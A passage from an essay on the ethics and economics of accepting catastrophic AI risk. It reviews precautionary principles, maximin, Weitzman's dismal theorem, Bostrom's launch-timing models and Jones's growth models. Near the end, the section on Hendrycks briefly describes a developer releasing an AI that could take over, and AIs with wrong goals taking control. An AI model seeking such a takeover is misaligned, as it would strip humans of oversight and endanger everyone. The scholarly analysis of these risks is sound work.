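Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them she is practically certain to die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice has one of three unattractive implications. On a reckless theory, we should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. On a timid theory, we may sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third implication is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless if values have no upper bound and timid if they do, so the ceiling in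 the previous section avoids recklessness but makes the theory timid.

A popular way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that this would also rescue absolute bans, since the tiny risks of crossing the street would no longer count. But what counts as a small probability depends on how we describe the possible outcomes. Martin Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and a rule that lets us ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, so we can't ignore it. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and we can ignore them all. An AI developer could dismiss the risk of disaster in the same way, by listing the many ways its system might cause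 one as separate outcomes.

Small risks also add up when people take them repeatedly, so someone who ignores each one may run a very large risk overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by the philosopher Petra Kosonen that more careful versions of the rule are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that look acceptable one by one but leave the trader worse off for certain.

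Martin Smith proposes instead that we ignore abnormal outcomes, those that would need a special explanation. A sober driver's fatal crash on a short trip is abnormal because we would look for a cause, such as faulty brakes. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some is not abnormal, because there is nothing more to explain. This approach blocks the trick of dividing up the outcomes, but it seems to bring back paralysis, because even one poisoned pill in a pile of 10³⁰ would still matter. It is also hard to apply to a new technology, since we don't yet know how the technology normally behaves.

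### Which of the three rules survives

The absolute ban is clearly the worst of the three rules that people might mean by "unacceptable whatever the benefit". It forbids everything unless it ignores small probabilities, and a ban that ignores them is a threshold.

A presumption avoids all these paradoxes, and Huemer ends up with something similar. If a harm that is sure to happen gives us a reason of weight *W* against an act, a probability *p* of that harm gives us a reason of weight *p* × *W*. If *W* is very large, only extraordinary benefits could justify a serious risk of extinction, and the weight doesn't jump at any particular probability. But *p* × *W* is always finite, so a large enough benefit will outweigh it. This may be the right view, but anyone who holds it can't consistently say that the benefit doesn't matter.

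The hard limit is the only one of the three that we can follow and that rules out some risks whatever the benefit. It works best for extinction, where the risks of separate acts combine into one risk that everybody shares. The limit has to apply to that combined risk rather than to each act alone. Below the limit, we still have to weigh the risk against the benefits.

The main drawback of an absolute limit is timidity. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, we must refuse a cure for every disease at a risk of 1 in 9,999, although we might accept a much smaller benefit at 1 in 10,001. Beckstead and Thomas show that the alternatives are also uncomfortable. If we reject timidity and keep the rest of our reasoning consistent, a large enough promised benefit could justify almost any risk to everyone alive.

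## Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

A hard limit on the probability of extinction is easy to apply if we know the probability. Aviation regulators can check a limit against decades of flight records, but we have no comparable record for human extinction. Decision theorists use the term "risk" when we know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, and "uncertainty" when we know the outcomes but can't give them meaningful probabilities. The latter is often called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a worse case, ignorance, in which we can't even list the outcomes. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the uncertainty about AI as greater than that about climate change, pandemics or genetic modification.

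We can sometimes apply a limit without an exact probability. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and credible estimates of a project's risk run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. Every estimate is above the limit, so we don't need to know which is right. The limit is harder to apply when the estimates fall on both sides of it, or when nobody can defend any estimate. Some writers think we should then ignore probabilities and consider only the worst possible outcome.

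### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Hansson's example, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake is assigned a value of −12, and the harm the iron would do to animals that drink the water a value of −5.

| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
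|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome (−12) is better than the worst outcome of acting (−17). The rule requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive under deep uncertainty. But it would still favour doing nothing if 99 out of 100 scientists were sure that only iron could save the lake.

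The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls had used to derive principles of justice. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that the rule leads to absurd decisions. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids taking the Chicago job, no matter how safe the flight or how good the job. It would also forbid crossing a street, driving over a bridge or getting married.

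The absolute ban failed because it led to this same paralysis. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when the option it picks has the highest expected value available, or close to it. His examples refute maximin as a general rule, but they are weaker against using it only when the probabilities are unknown, since we have a fairly good idea of how often planes crash. Anyone who defends this narrower rule has to say exactly when it applies.

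### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did so in 2006, drawing on conditions that Rawls had suggested. His "core" precautionary principle permits maximin only when all of the following are true:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
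- The threat is realistic.

The Chicago job doesn't meet these conditions, because we know roughly how dangerous flying is and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner thinks the conditions fit everyday precautions such as buying insurance. He also thinks disagreements about climate precautions are mostly about whether the conditions hold. The same is probably true of AI.

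The condition that the probabilities are unknown is the easiest to satisfy. As Häggström said of new AI models, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that one will cause a catastrophe. We can be confident that a program that reads X-rays won't end humanity, but we have less basis for estimating the risk from systems far more capable than any that people have tested.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin helps us avoid it only if the option it selects has an acceptable worst case. If a country stops developing AI, a less careful rival may build the dangerous system anyway, or a pandemic that AI could have helped prevent may kill everyone. If both options could lead to extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin can't choose between them. We would then have to compare how likely extinction is under each option, although maximin is meant for cases where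 we don't know the probabilities.

Gardiner's demand for realism is meant to exclude far-fetched possibilities of this kind. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that we have no probabilities, since dismissing a threat as unrealistic involves some judgement of how likely it is. One solution is to judge threats by their scientific plausibility. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether a hypothesis is coherent, whether it explains anything, and whether it has precedents or analogies. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, but it does have analogies, since humans have unintentionally driven many less capable species extinct. These analogies are enough reason to take the threat seriously, though they provide little evidence of how likely it is.

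The condition about gains is the contested one. Supporters of fast development expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone far richer, so they care a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Some, like Bostrom, don't regard the status quo as an acceptable minimum. If they are right, Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to AI, even if the probabilities are unreliable and the worst outcome is terrible.

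The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold when the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Extinction might then qualify even if the gains are huge. But the two sides disagree about whether any gain could outweigh a risk of extinction, so Aldred's version of the principle can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the conclusion.

A better defence is to consider what the cautious option gives up. Never building advanced AI would give up all its benefits, whereas delaying it by five years would give up only the benefits of having it five years sooner. Those may be very large for someone who is dying now, but they are much smaller for humanity as a whole. If the choice is between releasing a slightly better product this month or after another six months of testing, the gain from releasing it this month is mostly commercial. Gardiner's principle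 is therefore much more convincing as a case for delay than for a permanent ban.

A related rule, minimax regret, takes account of missed benefits. We measure how far each outcome falls short of the best we could have achieved in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. In the lake example, the largest regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so the rule recommends adding iron, whereas maximin recommends doing nothing. For AI, the recommendation would depend on whether a missed utopia is a greater loss than an avoidable extinction. Hansson rejects minimax regret as an account of precaution because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst cases.

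*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, points to the varied precautions people take in navigation and denies that any single formula captures them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the emphasis on missing probabilities. It recommends basing precaution on a general aversion to risk, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when we know exactly how likely they are. This is appealing, since extinction would be no less worrying if we learned that its probability was exactly 3%. But risk aversion need not mean considering only bad outcomes, and unless it does, benefits still carry some weight.

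### Sunstein's objection and his alternative

Precaution has long appeared in law, in weaker and stronger forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper about AI, cites an EU court ruling that authorities should put protecting health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests, which, taken literally, comes close to lexical priority.

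Sunstein thinks the weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because hardly anyone believes that we should wait for certainty before regulating. He criticizes a strong version, which requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation might endanger those things too. A ban on a new medicine may prevent unknown side effects, but it may also leave patients without a cure. The strong version therefore forbids both allowing the medicine and banning it.

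Defenders of precaution can reasonably reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that historical cases suggest the harms of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. In a typical example, regulators waited for proof that asbestos was linked to lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Sunstein's objection is much stronger when either choice might lead to catastrophe, as when two countries are racing to build AI and each fears what the other would do with it.

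Sunstein supports precaution in a narrower set of cases. In *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin particularly important for extremely bad outcomes whose probabilities scientists can't estimate, such as the worst scenarios of global warming. He calls his proposal the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the principle to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

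However, regulation ranges from safety tests to a complete ban, and the principle doesn't support all of these equally. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, Sunstein warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or potential "miracles", or create new uncertain dangers. AEI, an American think tank, likewise wants regulators to compare the worst that could happen if they allow an AI application with the worst that could happen if they don't, including lost benefits.

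These warnings bring benefits back into the decision. If a possible miracle can count against precaution, Sunstein's principle is a presumption rather than a hard limit. It still favours caution when little is lost by waiting, because delay keeps options open.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman also arrived at precaution, but he kept expected value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he applied it to catastrophes whose probabilities we have to estimate from limited evidence and found that it might not give a finite answer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

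An example with money shows how an expected loss can be infinite. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing £1 million, and smaller chances of losing ten times as much, a hundred times as much, and so on without end. In one case, each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 20 times less likely, and in the other, only 5 times less likely.

| Size of loss | Probability (20 times rarer each step) | Adds to expected loss | Probability (5 times rarer each step) | Adds to expected loss |
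|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 1 in 10 | £100,000 | 1 in 10 | £100,000 |
| £10 million | 1 in 200 | £50,000 | 1 in 50 | £200,000 |
| £100 million | 1 in 4,000 | £25,000 | 1 in 250 | £400,000 |
| £1 billion | 1 in 80,000 | £12,500 | 1 in 1,250 | £800,000 |

If a loss ten times larger is 20 times rarer, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total approaches £200,000. If it is only 5 times rarer, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. In that case, an analyst who ignored losses above £1 billion would report an expected loss of £1.5 million, and one who included losses up to £1 trillion would report £12.7 million. Neither figure is a reasonable approximation, because the total is not finite.

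Weitzman explains why catastrophes might be like this. Suppose that possible changes in humanity's future prosperity follow a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare. The problem arises because we don't know how wide the curve is. We have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, few or none of which are catastrophes, so we should average over many possible widths, including some very large ones. The averaged curve looks almost the same in the middle, but extreme outcomes are much more likely.

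The argument also depends on losses hurting more when people have less left. In the formula Weitzman uses, a little more consumption is worth *C*^(−η), where *C* is current consumption (what people have to live on) and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, people who have lost nine-tenths of their consumption value an extra pound 100 times as much as before.

To combine the two, let *Y* be the natural logarithm of *C*, so that a deeper disaster means a larger negative *Y*. The value of a little extra consumption is then *e*^(−η*Y*), which grows exponentially as the disaster deepens. The probability shrinks only in proportion to

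|*Y*|^(−(*n* + *k*)),

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects what we knew beforehand. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, however large *n* and *k* are. The expected value of having a little more in the future is therefore infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything today to secure it. Collecting more data makes *n* larger but never removes the problem.

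Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. He removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption, which amounts to deciding how much the survival of civilisation is worth. The trouble is that the answer then depends on this choice. If survival is worth λ times what a person consumes in a year, and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is *q*, then with η = 2 the share of its consumption that society should pay to remove the danger is

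1 − 1/(1 + λ*q*).

Weitzman calculates that we should pay 83% if the probability is 0.5% and λ is 1,000. A λ of about 100, the usual estimate for a single human life, gives 33%, and a λ of 10,000 gives 98%. Nobody knows which λ is right for the whole of civilisation.

Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", but asks whether it would stop all progress if people took it too literally. He lists pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes it might cover. The theorem might equally cover proposed remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and deliberately engineering the climate. We then couldn't decide by comparing the two sides, just as we can't when Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad. Weitzman therefore has to judge how much we know about each danger. He considers genetically modified crops much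 less worrying than climate change because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, whereas Taleb and colleagues concluded almost the reverse.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, accepts the mathematics, but in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) he concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. An earlier draft on the same subject, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), explains the conditions in detail.

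One condition is that the value of a little extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus shows how strange this is with the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, we should pay that much even if the probability of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus suggests treating extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad.

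The other condition is that the probability of economic collapse must not fall too quickly as the collapse gets deeper. In Nordhaus's simplified model, a number *a* measures how quickly it falls, and the theorem fails whenever η is less than *a* + 1. He estimated *a* at about 2.3 to 4.5, using economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second dataset. If *a* is 3, the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show and twice the value Weitzman considers plausible.

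This evidence is useful for studying recessions and wars, but weak for studying the end of civilisation. Each of those countries could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which would be impossible after a global collapse. The most extreme observations in the main sample all come from one country, Liberia. Weitzman argued that we can't learn how likely the worst outcomes are from the milder ones we have survived, and collecting more of the milder ones doesn't refute this argument.

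Nordhaus also argues from Antarctic ice cores that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, which would rule out the unlimited temperatures in Weitzman's example. Weitzman had expected such replies. A cut-off replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number may still be enormous and may depend mostly on where we put the cut-off. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

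The two economists agree more than this exchange suggests. Nordhaus distinguishes cases where rare disasters affect the best policy from cases where they leave no best policy at all. Suppose a city is deciding how far from an earthquake fault to allow building. If it considers only earthquakes that happen about once a century, 100 metres may be enough. If the right distance keeps growing as the city considers rarer earthquakes, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, cost-benefit analysis has failed. If it settles at 250 metres, the analysis works, even though rare earthquakes have changed the answer a lot.

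Extinction is probably like the case of the city that settles on 250 metres, because the loss is vast but finite. Cost-benefit analysis can then give an answer, but it will depend heavily on a probability nobody can measure and a value nobody can agree on. A developer who wants to go ahead can usually find defensible figures to support doing so, which strengthens the case for setting a risk limit in advance and making the developer show that the risk is below it. This doesn't prove that no benefit could justify a higher limit.

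Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policy that would change it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the chance of one shouldn't affect what we do. AI risk differs because developers create it and can choose not to, but one company's restraint reduces the danger only if its competitors don't build the same system anyway.

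## The argument that large benefits can justify a high risk of catastrophe

If extinction is a vast but finite loss, a large enough benefit could justify risking it. Bostrom has tried to estimate how much risk the benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might justify, and his figures are much higher than most people would guess. He starts by comparing its development to risky surgery, because most of us will die within a few decades unless someone learns to stop ageing, and superintelligence might find a way.

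### How Bostrom gets to 97%

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

Now suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeed. Launching raises life expectancy if

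(1 − *x*)·1400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people lived for another 60 instead of 40, the cut-off would be 33%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If people lived another 60 years and their lives were twice as good, the cut-off would rise from 33% to 67%.

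The arithmetic is right, but it relies on everyone receiving the longer life. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cut-off would still be 77%, even though the other nine would be taking that risk with no gain in life expectancy.

Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to call 97% an acceptable risk, because the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy. The paper considers only people who already exist, and he says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The calculation also assumes that we must launch now or never, an assumption he later changes.

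### When to launch

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year, but people continue to die of other causes while they wait. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by enough to make up for those deaths. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *ρ*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress and *ρ* is a discount rate, which makes later years of life count for less. If the risk is already below this level, the best time is now. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

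| Yearly cut in AI risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 2 years | 1% | 2 years | 1% |

Without discounting, the best launch date is latest when safety research makes moderate progress, because very fast progress soon removes the danger and very slow progress means people gain little by waiting. Discounting favours a later launch because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. It can instead favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

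A better future favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. If safety improves by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve our chances of reaching that future. An enormous benefit can still justify a large risk eventually in this model.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, so ten extra years are worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die immediately or live twice as long. Using estimates from health economics, he values a life of *L* years in proportion to *L*^0.74. This lowers the cut-off only from 97% to 93%. But someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Most people would surely refuse, so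 the adjustment is probably too small.

The model also overestimates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting. It turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. With that rate in the formula, safety improving by 10% a year and no discounting, the risk at which we should launch falls from 19% to about 6%. That threshold would rise again as today's population aged.

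Later versions of the model let the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Tests during the pause could show whether to shorten or extend it. A medical breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer. If we knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now.

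Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would bring the best date forward. He also warns that a badly designed pause might push the work into secret military programmes or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. These are reasonable concerns about how to carry out a pause, but they don't make the launch itself any safer.

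### How much risk wealth can justify

The main benefit in Bostrom's calculation is longer life. AI companies also promise economic growth, but the economist Charles Jones found that growth justifies much less risk than longer life does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the amount of risk that growth justifies depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which η measured in Weitzman's formula. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If η is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare cannot rise above a ceiling.

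Jones first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year it is used. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to start using the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

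If η is 1, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times richer and will have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption from the start and they should never use the AI at all.

Jones also considers an AI that poses a one-time risk when people first use it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, or if it makes everyone infinitely rich at once. In the last two columns, the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

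| η | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

It may seem odd that infinite wealth could justify only a 7% risk. But if we score being dead as 0 and an average American life today as 6, then with η at 2 the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth can add only one point, and ordinary growth would provide about half of that anyway, for a long-run average of 6.5. The gamble is worthwhile only if

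(1 − *x*)·7 > 6.5,

so *x* must be below about 7%. This is a practical example of how a ceiling on benefits can produce a hard limit. Nobody could raise this limit by promising more money.

The prospect of longer life can raise the acceptable risk, because the value of extra years isn't capped the way the value of extra wealth is. A developer who wants to justify a 20% risk therefore needs good evidence that its AI will make people live much longer, or else must assume that η is close to 1. Jones prefers values above 1 because, at 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing.

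It may still be worth spending a great deal to reduce a risk that is below the cut-off. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. The justified spending averages more than 8% of GDP across his simulations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that reducing even a low risk is worthwhile unless the benefits of wealth have no upper limit.

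Knowledge is another possible benefit. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says he might accept a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, which he calls his Faust parameter, in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 2% risk would mean 160 million expected deaths among people now alive, many of whom might not want those answers.

This figure is separate from another 2% in the same post, Aaronson's estimate of the probability that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favours continuing AI research with extreme caution. The Faust parameter is the risk he would accept, so evidence that AI is safer or more dangerous than he believed would change his estimate but not necessarily the parameter.

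### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's best launch date depends heavily on leaving out future generations. By Häggström's figures, including 10¹⁶ future lives multiplies the expected deaths from any extinction risk by more than a million.

We have to weigh any reduction in extinction risk from delay against the 62 million people who die in a year of it. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay must cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than are lost. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people, a cut of 1 in 160 million is enough. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

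Leaving out future people also hides the difference between killing everyone and killing nearly everyone. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the probability that everyone dies. His simplest calculation therefore gives the same answer for a 96% chance of extinction as for a plan that certainly kills 96% of people and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Most of us would call that plan mass murder. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction should think that taking the 96% chance of extinction is even worse, because the plan leaves 320 million survivors. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. That is a good reason to condemn the plan more strongly, but it doesn't make a 96% chance of extinction acceptable.

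But counting future people doesn't always strengthen the case for waiting, because they would also benefit if AI protected humanity from other dangers. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would remove every other threat to humanity's survival. If those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if we wait about 22 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. If they carry a 1% chance per year, the best time to launch is after little more than a year, at a risk of almost 9%.

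Jones found an even larger effect. When he gave the future much more weight, with η at 2, the highest risk worth taking for infinite wealth fell from 7% to 3%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the same change in weight raised the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. If the birth rate stays the same, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the benefit to all those extra people eventually outweighs almost any risk. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, which doubles the population. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

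Counting future people can therefore support extreme caution or extreme recklessness, depending on what we assume about AI's effect on population and other risks, so governments would be unwise to base a risk limit on it. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give a different reason for leaving these arguments out of government policy. The arguments would require governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

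### Häggström's objections to Bostrom

Häggström complains that Bostrom's calculation ignores much of what people care about. He suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of Bostrom could say that these people are confused about what they want, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to gamble with their lives on that basis.

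Häggström may be overestimating how much people agree. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a 20% risk, and few people have thought seriously about living for a thousand years. But these differences are also a problem for Bostrom's argument, because a launch exposes everyone to the same risk, including people who would never have accepted it, which is why Häggström thinks consent matters.

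He also objects that many existing people care about what happens after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for those already alive. He suggests that it roughly cancels out, since old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their grandparents'. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out, because they would lose everything in an extinction and don't need an early launch to save them from old age.

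Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, without discounting. Launching in nine years, at a risk of 19%, would maximize life expectancy. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. He fears that politicians and AI executives will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom defends this approach on the grounds that philosophers often work out what a single view implies, and that governments in practice care more about their present citizens than about distant generations. Studying one consideration at a time is reasonable,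 but Bostrom concludes the paper by likening the development of superintelligence to surgery rather than Russian roulette, and many readers will take that as a verdict on the whole question.

### Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians at AI companies

Häggström complains that Bostrom ignores future generations, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks worries about people who care a great deal about the future but don't mind whether humans are in it. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness minus suffering across all beings that can feel. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans while using less energy, a total utilitarian might conclude that they should have nearly all the world's resources. On this view, human extinction would not be a great loss if happy AIs replaced us. The 10¹⁶ future lives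 that seemed to justify so much caution might then be AI lives, and risking human extinction for them might seem justified.

Hendrycks cites an earlier paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses giving such AIs 99.99% of resources and leaving 0.01% for humans. He accepts that utilitarians at AI companies may not want humanity to die out, but he worries that they might have to choose between protecting humans and allowing a far happier future for AIs. If voters decided to keep AIs under human control, for example, a utilitarian developer might be tempted to release an AI that could take over. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarian influence at these companies an insider threat and thinks the government should eventually block it.

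His evidence that many developers think this way is weak. Much of it is friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect AI company staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. That is alarming if right, but it is one person's estimate.

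*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on an effective altruist forum, praised the essay as well-informed and urged members of the movement to prepare an answer. One of several people who replied pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals would probably not make anyone happy, human or AI, so utilitarians have as much reason as anyone to prevent it from taking over. This argument is convincing for accidental disasters, but it wouldn't deter developers who think they have built an AI that shares their values.

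Another reply was that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction, and that a utilitarian may doubt whether AIs can be happy at all. So utilitarianism doesn't always favour replacing humans, but this reply leaves open what utilitarians would do if they became confident that AIs were happier than us, which is the case Hendrycks has in mind.

The same critic objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and that slave owners would also have disliked being told to count everyone's interests equally. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory in which we care more about those we are more closely connected to. Another objection was that this might excuse racism or nationalism, which Hendrycks denies. But his case against letting developers gamble with humanity doesn't depend on Eigenism. He also argues that most of the public rejects the values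 behind the gamble and that a small group has no right to take it for everyone else. This would be a serious objection even if the utilitarians were right about what makes a future good.

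## Consent and the right not to be exposed to risk

Hendrycks's objection that a small group has no right to gamble on everyone's behalf applies whatever the odds. A woman may stake her own savings on a business that will probably fail, but she may not stake her neighbour's savings on a better one without permission, even if she means to share the profits. Expected value calculations leave out this difference because they add up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

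### Why a favourable total isn't enough

Hansson objects that ordinary risk analysis ignores what philosophers call the separateness of persons, so a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. If a dentist hurts you today to spare you worse pain next year, you get the benefit yourself, but if he hurts you to spare a stranger, the stranger's benefit doesn't make up for your pain.

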